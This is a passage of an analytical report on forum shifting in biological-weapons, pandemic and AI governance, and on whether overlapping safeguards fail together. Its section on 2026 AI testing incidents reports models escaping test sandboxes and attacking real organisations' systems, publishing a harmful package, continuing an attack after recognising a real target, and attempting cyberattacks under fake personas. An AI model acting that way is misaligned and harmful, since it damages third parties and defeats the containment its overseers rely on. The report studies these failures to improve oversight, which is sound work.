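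The claim about intentions is the hardest to prove, because governments also make narrow agreements when they are unsure what they want or when a single ministry is in charge of the subject. Weaker states change forums too, as developing countries did in the dispute over plant genes. A fair test has to establish who moved an issue, what they would have got by staying in the old forum, and whether the new rules constrained the strongest states.

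### Four ways to choose a forum

Forum shopping includes several quite different actions, and a weak state can afford some of them more easily than others.

| Action | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a venue for a dispute | Membership of several bodies, and good lawyers | The United States takes a complaint about magazines to the World Trade Organization |
| Leaving a body | The ability to do without its benefits | The United States withdraws from the World Health Organization |
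| Creating a body | Partners who want to join | The United States launches the Proliferation Security Initiative |
| Shifting an issue to change the rules | Votes or allies in the second body | Developing countries take plant genes to the Food and Agriculture Organization |

Marc Busch studied the first of these in trade law, where a government can often complain either to the WTO or under a regional agreement. In 1996 the United States challenged Canada's restrictions on foreign magazines. The North American trade agreement had an exemption for cultural industries, so the Americans went to the WTO, and they won. Busch argues that governments also think about precedent, because a ruling that helps a country today may help its opponents later.

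Laurence Helfer calls the last action regime shifting. After the TRIPS agreement strengthened patents in 1994, developing countries and campaigners raised the issue in health, biodiversity and human rights bodies. They developed arguments there and took them back to the WTO, whose members declared in 2001 that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. According to Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier, forum shoppers want a favourable decision, whereas regime shifters want to change the wider system of rules.

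The choice of forum can matter even when two bodies have the same members. Alter and Raustiala point out that an organisation with an economic mandate, a staff of economists and regular contact with industry will probably interpret a rule differently from an environmental organisation that works closely with civil society.

Moving an issue to another forum is the easiest option for weaker states to use, because many UN bodies give each country one vote. A majority can adopt a text there but may be unable to make a powerful minority follow it.

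### Biological weapons after 2001

The parties to the BWC held a review conference in November 2001, four months after the American rejection. John Bolton, a senior American official, accused Iraq, North Korea and several other countries in his speech of pursuing biological weapons. On the last day the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol, and the conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed, the parties agreed only to hold yearly meetings on subjects such as national laws and laboratory security.

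Meanwhile, the United States was looking for ways to stop shipments. In December 2002, Spanish forces acting on American intelligence boarded a North Korean freighter, the *So San*, and found Scud missiles bound for Yemen. American officials could find no legal basis for seizing them and let the ship go.

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative the following May. Eleven countries, including the United States, agreed on its principles by September. They promised to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials where national and international law already allowed it. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget. The United States also signed agreements with countries that register large numbers of merchant ships. Liberia's agreement lets Americans board a suspect ship if Liberian officials do not answer a request within two hours.

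Bush also asked the UN for a resolution against the spread of these weapons. The Security Council's five permanent members negotiated the draft among themselves for months before showing it to everyone else. China insisted on removing a reference to interdiction. Pakistan, then an elected member, and several countries outside the Council objected that 15 states should not write laws for the whole world. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004.

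The Proliferation Security Initiative closely matches the strategies that Benvenisti and Downs describe. It is narrow and has no officials of its own, and a small group wrote its principles before inviting others to support them. Resolution 1540 fits less well because it came from the most powerful central institution. Strong states were willing to use a central body when they controlled it. Centralisation does not necessarily protect weaker states, which had more influence over the protocol than over a resolution that five countries drafted first.

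Changing forums also changed the problem governments were trying to solve. Under the protocol, international visitors could have entered American laboratories. The new instruments dealt with smugglers, suppliers and terrorists, and required the United States to do little that it was not already doing.

The two new instruments were still useful because the BWC deals mainly with states, and creating both within three years was an achievement after the long protocol talks. But they did not provide a way to check on governments, which was the protocol's purpose.

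### Indonesia withholds bird flu samples

Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent influenza viruses to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Its experts use them to track changes in the virus and prepare strains for vaccines. Countries sent samples for free, and companies could use them to make and sell vaccines.

By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its permission. Indonesia would have had to buy that vaccine, competing with much richer customers in a pandemic, so it stopped sending virus samples abroad.

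The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, justified this with a rule from another regime, the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises each country's sovereign rights over its genetic resources. Indonesia argued that these resources included viruses found on its territory. American officials replied that withholding samples endangered everyone and was inconsistent with the International Health Regulations. Neither legal argument was conclusive. The convention's drafters had mostly been thinking about useful plants and animals, and the health regulations required countries to share information about outbreaks but did not expressly mention samples.

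In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, where each WHO member has one vote, called for new terms on sharing viruses and benefits. Negotiations lasted until April 2011, and the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework a month later. The framework relies on binding contracts, though it is not a treaty. A vaccine manufacturer that receives samples through the network must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as giving the WHO at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserving that share at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also contribute about half of its running costs each year.

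This was a clear gain for a weaker state, and it is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the power-based view. Indonesia used the overlap between two regimes to challenge an arrangement that favoured rich countries. Manufacturers accepted new duties, though Indonesia did not get ownership rights over the viruses.

However, the way Indonesia won partly supports Benvenisti and Downs. They say that weak states lose when fragmentation stops them from linking issues, and Indonesia succeeded by linking samples with vaccines inside one organisation. Indonesia also had samples that every vaccine manufacturer needed. A poor country without dangerous outbreaks could have made the same legal argument to no effect. While Indonesia withheld its samples, the world knew less about a virus that might have caused a pandemic.

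### The second dispute over samples

The 2011 framework covers only influenza, so its contracts did not apply to COVID-19. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement but left its hardest question, how to share pathogens and the products developed from them, to a later annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The agreement cannot take effect without the annex (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

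The original deadline was May 2026. By then governments were still far apart, and they extended the talks by a year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes the two models that they discussed in July:

- **The Africa Group's federated model:** Countries or regions keep the samples and raw data. Anyone who wants access has to accept binding terms early.
- **The European Union's hybrid model:** Existing laboratories and databases continue to operate, but shared rules connect them. Different users could have different kinds of access.

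Both models include a laboratory network that the WHO would coordinate, legally binding contracts, and a permanent identifier for each sample, so that officials could trace it and any genetic data produced from it. Negotiators disagree about when a user must promise something in return. More than 80 countries had already proposed standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that strict duties from the earliest stage of research would slow science and encourage companies to bypass the system.

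Indonesia again wants firm commitments. It belongs to the Group for Equity, 33 mostly developing and emerging countries that also include Brazil, China and India. But withholding samples is a weaker threat than it was in 2007. Researchers can now design some vaccines from a genetic sequence, as they did for COVID-19 within days of the sequence being published, and a sequence is much easier to copy than a virus. This helps explain why access to data has become so contentious. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries wanted users to be able to obtain sequences anonymously, which would make it very difficult to hold anyone to a promise about vaccines.

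Developing countries have responded by refusing to accept a duty to share until they know what they will receive. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from an advocacy network sympathetic to these countries, quotes a delegate who explicitly links the two. Many countries, particularly developed ones, want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, since a virus found in a remote animal population may not threaten anyone yet.

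In September negotiators also removed a note about leaving influenza out of the new system. They have not settled the definition. If influenza stays in, they will have to decide how the annex fits with the 2011 framework.

The November talks ended without an agreed text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the WHO's members cited "significant progress" on both access and benefits, and that three more rounds are planned between January and March 2027. Governments still hope to finish by May.

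So far, developing countries have been able to block a deal they dislike but not to get the one they want. The United States has chosen to leave the WHO, which only a strong state can easily do. It says that its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). It will have no vote on the annex and no obligation to comply with it, so other countries will have to hope that American manufacturers sign contracts voluntarily.

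### An AI panel moves to the OECD

The G7 works by agreement among its members, so the United States could stop the International Panel on AI that Canada and France proposed in 2018. American officials feared that the panel would restrict innovation.

Canada and France then turned the idea into the Global Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU as members and a secretariat at the OECD. The United States had blocked the sponsors' earlier effort but joined this one, partly because they had changed the venue and design and partly because it wanted democratic countries to counter China's approach to AI.

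In return, they accepted a weaker body. The partnership organised working groups and practical projects rather than regular assessments that governments would have to respond to. China was not a member. The UN created a panel closer to the original idea only in 2025, through the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The power-based view explains the delay quite well, but the United States could not prevent the idea's revival.

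### Autonomous weapons in two forums

For 13 years, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that the strongest resistance to a binding treaty on these weapons came mostly from the United States and Russia.

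Countries that want stronger rules have therefore also gone to the General Assembly, where they can win votes by a large margin. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records two results from December 2025:

- A resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against.
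- A resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems passed by 118 votes to 9. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

In October 2026, 163 countries supported a call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The United States and Russia vote together against rules that would limit their own weapons, despite disagreeing about much else. This is good evidence for the power-based view, although China was not among the opponents in any of these three votes.

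The CCW's members met again in Geneva the next month. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they agreed to have experts spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. Deen's headline goes too far, because the CCW has moved from discussion to drafting an instrument. But the most reluctant states can still refuse to make that instrument binding.

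It is unclear whether the Assembly's vote helped produce this result. A large majority can make members of a stalled forum more willing to act by showing that supporters might leave. That threat is weaker if the states that would stay own many of the weapons.

### Rival organisations and a private dialogue

The two leading AI powers have chosen forums differently. China is creating a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. The United States has mostly refused central authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his country totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. But the United States has not abandoned international forums. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called on American diplomats in those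 forums to promote innovation and oppose authoritarian influence.

This competition may help weaker countries, a possibility that Benvenisti and Downs do not emphasise. A government that wants computing power or training can compare what China, the UN and Western partners offer, whereas a single provider would have less reason to be generous. But competition for members could also make every provider reluctant to attach strict safety conditions. A country could then gain access to AI but become less protected against dangerous systems.

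*High vs. Low AGI* argues that forums matter much less where AI is a military or intelligence asset. Companies and regulators meet often over specific problems, which makes some cooperation possible. People in secret programmes rarely meet their counterparts abroad, so each side judges the other by a general idea of its intentions. These programmes also lack the shared norms, openness and verification that a regime needs, so choosing a better forum would not help.

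On this view, governments compete over which parts of AI count as strategic. In October 2022 the United States placed new export controls on advanced chips for national security reasons. European governments and companies have resisted pressure to cut ties with Chinese suppliers, citing the costs. According to the same paper, China benefits from keeping the line between civilian and military work unclear. Reclassifying a technology has much the same effect as changing forums, because different officials then apply different rules.

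The argument includes something that maps of AI institutions leave out, but its main historical analogy is weak. The analogy relies on research published in 2020, which found that the EU and Russia kept trading and cooperating on energy despite their political conflict. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil, and its imports of Russian gas fell steeply. Strategic conflict can disrupt commercial cooperation even after the two have seemed separate for years.

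The dialogue that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026 also casts doubt on the strongest version of the claim. Rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and remained adversaries. A channel for AI incidents could be similarly useful, and two countries can set one up much faster than 193 can.

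The dialogue between Washington and Beijing also excludes every other country, including those that an accident or attack with an advanced model could harm. Those countries cannot raise military AI in the UN's own dialogue either. If Washington and Beijing reach an understanding, others may have to accept it, much as they accepted Resolution 1540.

### When a new forum breaks a deadlock

Powerful states gain more from being able to stay outside an agreement than from having many forums. The United States defeated the BWC protocol when those negotiations were the main forum for the subject, and it could probably have done the same in a more centralised body. Having many forums does make refusal easier to defend, because a government can reject an agreement in one forum and point to its work in another.

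A new forum is most likely to break a deadlock when it can make progress without the state that was blocking the old one. For example, countries could intercept shipments without waiting for every party to the BWC to agree. A new forum can also help when the blocking state accepts a different design, as happened with the AI partnership, or when a weaker state has something others need, as Indonesia did.

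Moving an issue to a new forum weakens the rules only when the new forum leaves out the duty that caused the disagreement and nobody takes it up elsewhere. This happened with visits to biological laboratories after 2001. Governments may still have good reasons for such a move, but they should not count it as progress on the original problem.

The autonomous weapons talks may soon provide another test. If the CCW's experts fail to agree on binding rules within their two years, supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did. The United States and Russia could stay out, but the treaty might still affect them if its members refused to sell them components, host their systems or join operations that used autonomous weapons. Without such commitments, the treaty would mainly bind countries that had already decided to limit their own use of these weapons.

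## Whether overlapping safeguards back each other up

Even when powerful states refuse new duties, existing institutions might still protect people if their safeguards overlap, so that one can catch what another misses. *The Digital Gorilla* counts this redundancy among the strengths of polycentric structures. Engineers have relied on redundancy for decades and have learned that backups sometimes fail together.

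### The arithmetic of duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau brought the idea into the study of government with his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He challenged administrators' tendency to treat two agencies doing the same job as waste, using a result from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann's solution was to feed the same data into several identical machines and accept the answer that most of them gave (Downer 2009, *When Failure is an Option*).

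Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's conclusion that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". A second organisation can also expose errors that the first cannot see in its own work. According to the same article, the US Defense Department paid an average of over $400 million per rocket launch and learned this was too much only when SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

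Suppose that three bodies check the same activity and each misses 20 per cent of violations. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same violation 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Out of 125 violations, a single body would miss 25, but only one would get past all three.

Now suppose that a quarter of each body's failures have a single shared cause. That cause operates 5 per cent of the time and disables all three checks at once. In the other 95 per cent of cases, each body misses about 15.8 per cent on its own, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20 per cent. The joint miss rate is then

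0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054

or about 5 per cent, nearly seven times the rate for independent checks. The next table extends the calculation to other cases.

| Number of checks | Failures independent | A tenth share one cause | A quarter share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2% | 5% |

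Two fully independent checks do better than any number of checks that share a quarter of their failures. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) states that no amount of redundancy can push the total failure rate below the rate of common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Jones reports that common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures, and that adding identical units beyond the first two or three usually helps little.

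That figure is for equipment, which fails from causes such as storms and wear. It is probably too low for safeguards against people, because someone who wants to hide a weapons programme will look for a weakness that all the backups share.

Overlap also produces more false alarms. If each of three bodies wrongly accuses 5 per cent of innocent laboratories, and their errors are independent, about 14 per cent of innocent laboratories will face at least one accusation. Somebody then has to decide which alarms to believe. Downer points out that engineers cannot keep adding backups for whatever makes this decision, because each backup would need another judge. In 1989 a British Midland jet crashed after the pilot shut down the healthy engine instead of the failing one. In biosecurity the Security Council often has to decide, and a veto there can make a correct alarm useless.

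### How backups come to fail together

Downer collects cases in which engineers wrongly thought that backups were independent. In 1982 a Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because it flew through volcanic ash. The industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. Control passed to an identical computer, which did the same thing milliseconds later. On a Lockheed airliner, the same maintenance staff had serviced all three engines and left the same seals out of each.

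Experiments found that backups with different designs failed together less often than identical ones, but more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Downer suggests that engineers with similar training, given the same problem description, tend to arrive at similar designs. Using different kinds of evidence helps more. US Navy navigators, for example, compare a satellite position with bearings on landmarks, and a fault in one will rarely produce a matching error in the other.

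A backup can also fail while nobody is using it. American regulators criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because its reserve part did so little that it could break without anyone noticing. A team of UN investigators that governments rarely call on could likewise lose its skills unless it runs regular exercises.

Adding backup units can even increase the danger. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a one in ten chance of failing and one in ten of those failures destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is 2.8 per cent with two engines and 3.9 per cent with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of a destructive failure by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power.

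Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) raised a similar doubt about people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains Sagan's three reasons and tests them in a computer simulation.

The first problem with adding safeguards is common-cause error. Every additional guard is another person whom terrorists might recruit, and one traitor may be able to defeat the whole force. The second is shirking, in which people pay less attention because they know others are watching. The last is overcompensation, in which managers who feel well protected take on more dangerous work, which offsets the added safety.

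In the simulation, the risk of traitors made security fall after an initial rise. Shirking alone only wasted guards, but it made the damage from traitors worse. Greater risk-taking alone did not reduce security either, but it brought the facilities close to the point where a traitor could do serious harm. Security recovered when managers expanded their capacity to supervise guards as they hired more. Ghaffarzadegan chose the strength of each effect, so the simulation cannot show how common such reversals are.

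Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the benefit of adding guards depends heavily on how much shirking each addition is assumed to cause. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. If each addition instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 5 per cent of its current level, the force as a whole becomes almost fully effective. Bunn knew of no public data that could show which assumption is more realistic. He also argued that a larger force can handle traitors better because it has enough people to require two at any critical task.

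Sagan's warning therefore gives three things to look for when a government or company claims that several bodies are watching the same risk, but it does not show that extra safeguards usually backfire.

### Who watches a biological laboratory

Many of the measures in biology's web of prevention depend on the same government telling the truth.

| Layer | Who makes the observation | What a cheating government can control |
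|---|---|---|
| Yearly BWC reports | The government itself | The whole report |
| Reports under Resolution 1540 | The government itself | The whole report |
| Official outbreak notices | National health officials | What they send and when |
| Export controls | Supplier countries | The buyer's name and stated purpose |
| DNA synthesis screening | Companies | Whether it orders DNA or makes its own |
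| Foreign intelligence | Other governments | How well it hides the work |
| Whistle-blowers | People inside the programme | Threats and punishment |

If a government decides to lie, the first three layers are likely to fail together. In the earlier calculation, three checks that all fail for the same reason still miss 20 per cent. This is a problem for Zakaria and Naik's 2025 plan, which relies partly on all three layers. The plan's satellite images and trade records would add more protection, because they come from outside the government under review.

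Declarations are still useful because outside evidence can contradict them. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told UN inspectors that it had no offensive biological weapons programme. The inspectors asked foreign suppliers what they had sold to Iraq and found that it had imported far more growth medium for culturing bacteria than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. It dropped that denial the following month, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

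Disease surveillance is independent only where doctors and laboratories can report without official permission. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Local doctors had seen the patients, but the state controlled the records, and outside scientists could not investigate there until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two pathologists had kept tissue samples, which helped show that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was mainly from people who had worked in it, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989.

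Intelligence agencies that rely on the same source can appear to confirm one another without making a claim any more likely to be true. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories depended largely on an informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account. Relying on him led to a false accusation, which can be as dangerous as a missed violation.

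More of the safeguards are independent when the attacker acts alone. A DNA supplier, a customs officer and a laboratory colleague work for different employers and see different things. But they back each other up only if the attacker has to get past all of them. Someone who already has the organism does not have to go through the DNA supplier, and someone working in a country without controls may face none of these checks.

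When an attacker can choose the route, every route needs a working check, so the safeguards as a whole become less reliable as routes multiply. In a similar example from Acquisition Talk, a process with 100 steps that each work 99 per cent of the time succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time.

The layers also share information, which can make them less effective as backups. Because the DNA suppliers' screening database draws on the Australia Group's control list, a dangerous organism missing from that list could get past both export officials and DNA suppliers. Polycentric governance requires bodies to adjust to each other, but they also need to make different mistakes if they are to back each other up. Sharing warnings helps them adjust and does little to make their mistakes more alike, while sharing a single list makes it more likely that they will all miss the same thing.

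### The AI testing incidents of 2026

To test whether an AI model could carry out cyberattacks, developers ask it to attack imaginary targets in a closed environment. In 2026 several models reached real systems during such tests, and these incidents provide unusually detailed evidence about who notices when a safeguard fails.

In the first incident to become public, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

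OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led another developer, Anthropic, to review its own past tests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests the same day, and by the next day had identified three incidents in which models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, but the earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

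All three incidents involved environments from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for their developers. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the test machines were connected to the internet when both companies thought they were not. OpenAI, Meta and Google later disclosed similar breaches during Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all four companies' cases were part of the same issue. In Google's case, the Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

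| Developer and test | When it happened | How the developer learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal test | 11–13 July | Traced the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed | 16–21 July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | Reviewed its own records | 30 July |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | May | Notice from Irregular in late July | By 7 August |
| Meta, with Irregular | May | Notice from Irregular in late July | Early August |
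| Google, with Irregular | May | Notice from Irregular in late July | 18 September |

Constantin is the source for the notices in the last three rows, and reports that Irregular told the relevant developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic, however, says that in its own case it found the problem and told Irregular on 27 July. Both accounts can be true if Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic and then warned its other clients.

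SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* rightly separates the Hugging Face attack, in which the models broke through a barrier, from the incidents in Irregular's tests, where the barrier was missing. Four developers had reported breaches in outside tests, but they shared one test supplier and one underlying fault, so the reports were not four independent signs that developers were losing control of their models.

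The shared fault does not explain everything the models did. Anthropic reports that its oldest model in these tests continued its attack after recognising that a target was real, while its newest one stopped. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* that his company's error had started the problem and the models had then made it worse by acting in unexpected ways.

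### One mistaken belief, several safeguards

Anthropic's account shows how one mistake can disable safeguards as different as containment, monitoring and the models' own caution. Everyone believed that the environment was closed, so Anthropic ran the models without the monitoring and misuse filters that it uses for the public versions. Anthropic says that those protections would have blocked the behaviour. Its instructions repeated the mistake by telling the models that they had no internet access, so the models mostly treated real organisations as part of the exercise. Their training might otherwise have made them stop.

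This is clearly a common-cause failure, and it also resembles Sagan's overcompensation, because confidence in one barrier led people to remove others. They had a reason, since a test with every filter on would not have measured what the model itself could do. Shirking is harder to establish. Anthropic says either company could have checked the connections beforehand or read the records more thoroughly. Each may have assumed the other had done so, but neither has said this.

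One outside safeguard did limit harm. A model misidentified a public software registry as part of the simulation and published a harmful package there. The registry's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner, Anthropic believes, had treated packages from that registry as safe. The removal did not lead anyone to the cause, which remained unknown until Anthropic's review.

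The outside test was an additional safeguard, but it created a new route to the internet. In this respect it resembles the extra engine in Downer's example. More testers can find more problems, but each needs access to a powerful model and an environment secure enough to contain it.

### Three kinds of tester

The developers, governments and outside companies that test AI differ in what they can see and who pays them.

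| Tester | Access | Funding | Likely shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Usually the fullest, including early models and internal records | The developer | Confidence in the company's own safeguards |
| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Largely what developers agree to provide | Taxpayers | Dependence on developers' cooperation |
| Commercial evaluator, such as Irregular | What its contract allows | Clients and investors | One faulty environment can affect many clients |

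Commercial evaluators add variety, which is one reason Anthropic gives for using them, but the market is small. Irregular, one such evaluator, was founded in 2023, has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million from venture capital firms, according to The Indian Express. If several developers choose the same evaluator, their outside checks count as only one for the industry as a whole.

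An evaluator that works for the companies it tests may also be reluctant to tell the public about them. In early August, Martin asked Irregular whether other clients had been affected, and the firm replied that its investigation was continuing and that it could not give further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later. Confidentiality duties may explain why Irregular did not say more, but other organisations that might have been affected had to wait for information.

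Government institutes do not depend on developers for money, so they should find it easier to report bad news. *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*, Attack of the Fanboy's secondhand report based on BBC coverage, describes tests in which the UK's institute found models attempting cyberattacks with fake human profiles. Anthropic replied that the tests were "not representative" of its production models, and OpenAI said that they did not reflect how the public typically uses its AI. The disagreement may be about what each test measured, but it shows that an institute can reach a less comfortable conclusion than a developer and that nobody has the job of deciding between them.

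Different funding does not guarantee different methods. Anthropic's own cyber tests have included benchmarks that outsiders can also use. If developers, institutes and contractors all run the same benchmark, they may agree because they share its blind spots. Separate funding also cannot fill gaps in knowledge that all testers share. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, told The Indian Express that testing these models is like the blind leading the blind, since even their makers do not fully know what they can do.

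More access would not have been enough either. The evidence of the breaches had been in the test records since April, and both Anthropic and Irregular could have looked for it. Anthropic and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, have since discussed a review that would give METR all the transcripts and some access to the models. Such a review is most useful if done routinely, because a review that begins after a disclosure cannot show whether METR would have found the problem first.

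### What would count as real redundancy

A record of cases in which a second body caught what the first had missed would be better evidence of redundancy than the number of bodies that examine a laboratory or a model, which is weak evidence. The Hugging Face incident is one such case, although the second body was the victim. Anthropic's discovery is a weaker example because its own staff found the problem, but they looked only after a competitor had published bad news. In both cases the warning passed between organisations that had no authority over one another, as supporters of polycentric governance would hope. But both warnings came after the damage, and no rule required Anthropic to act on the one it received.

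Better records would make such cases easier to find. SC Media recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt" showing how the test was set up, so that when a fault emerges months later, the evaluator can tell each client whether it was affected. Regulators could also ask who examined a system before a failure emerged and what they concluded. Without that information, regulators cannot distinguish a success by the second body from one by the first.

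Planting faults would test this more directly. Bunn suggested using mock attacks on nuclear sites to measure how guards perform, and others could do something similar for AI and DNA screening. Suppose an organiser plants 100 faults in a test environment and gives it to two teams separately. If each team misses 20 and their errors are independent, about four faults should get past both. If both miss the same 12, the teams share a weakness, and a third team with the same training and tools would probably add little. To test DNA suppliers, the organiser could place harmless practice orders that ought to trigger a review and compare which companies let the same ones through.

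Nobody can plant a secret state weapons programme in this way, so researchers have to rely on the few programmes that some safeguard, defector or victim eventually exposed. They therefore cannot tell from a record of successful second checks how many programmes escaped every check.

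## Whether joining more biological weapons agreements goes with fewer weapons programmes

One way to study whether the web of prevention as a whole keeps governments from building biological weapons is to compare many countries over many years and check whether those that join more agreements run fewer weapons programmes. Individual successes and failures cannot answer this question. Cerutti (2018) made such a cross-country comparison in *Attributes, compliance and effectiveness of nested regimes*, using a dataset she built for her doctoral thesis.

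She asked whether governments join the regime complex, whether they do what it requires, and whether fewer of them pursue or hold biological weapons as a result. Her evidence is strongest on the first question and weakest on the third.

### What counts as joining

The dataset has one entry for each country in each year and covers 24 arrangements: 15 on security, six on health and three on the environment. Cerutti included health and environmental agreements when senior officials at the BWC's support unit and the UN disarmament office considered them critical. She left out regional agreements and texts that only amended or repeated earlier ones.

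Nearly every state has joined the BWC, so membership of that treaty alone reveals little about how committed a government is. The number of agreements a state has joined varies much more. Cerutti calls this number the state's embeddedness, and uses it to calculate an embeddedness index:

embeddedness index = agreements joined ÷ agreements the state may join

A state that has joined 12 of the 20 agreements open to it scores 0.6. Cerutti counts a state as having joined a treaty if it has ratified it. Informal arrangements have nothing to ratify, so she uses substitutes, such as whether a government took part in the opening meeting.

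The index gives every agreement the same weight, which Cerutti acknowledges is a simplification. A state that had joined only the nine health and environmental agreements would score 9/24, or 0.375, the same as a state that had joined only nine security agreements. The index also ignores reservations, which 23 of the 140 parties to the Geneva Protocol still had when Cerutti wrote.

### Which states take part

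Every recognised state has joined at least one of the 24 agreements. The share of agreements that the average state has joined rose from about 20 per cent in the 1960s to about 60 per cent. That share has been fairly stable since the 1980s, even though the number of agreements doubled in forty years, so states have joined new agreements roughly as fast as they appeared.

The averages for individual regions and countries differ widely:

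| Region or country | Average share of available agreements joined |
|---|---|
| Europe and the Americas | 52% |
| Asia and Africa | 40% |
| Oceania | 38% at most |
| United Kingdom | Over 90% |
| Russia, including the Soviet Union | 74% |
| China | 71% |
| United States | 64% |
| India | 47% |
| Somalia, Cambodia and Namibia | Under 20% |

Cerutti ran regressions on data for 1961–2000 to find which traits of states go with joining agreements. She used fixed effects, which compare each country mainly with itself at other times and so remove lasting differences between countries. States joined more agreements when they belonged to more international organisations, were regional powers or faced a nuclear threat, and when more of the world's states had joined the BWC. In the model she found most informative, democracies and states that traded more also joined more agreements, while states with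 more civil unrest joined fewer. States with a nuclear-armed ally or greater national capabilities also joined fewer.

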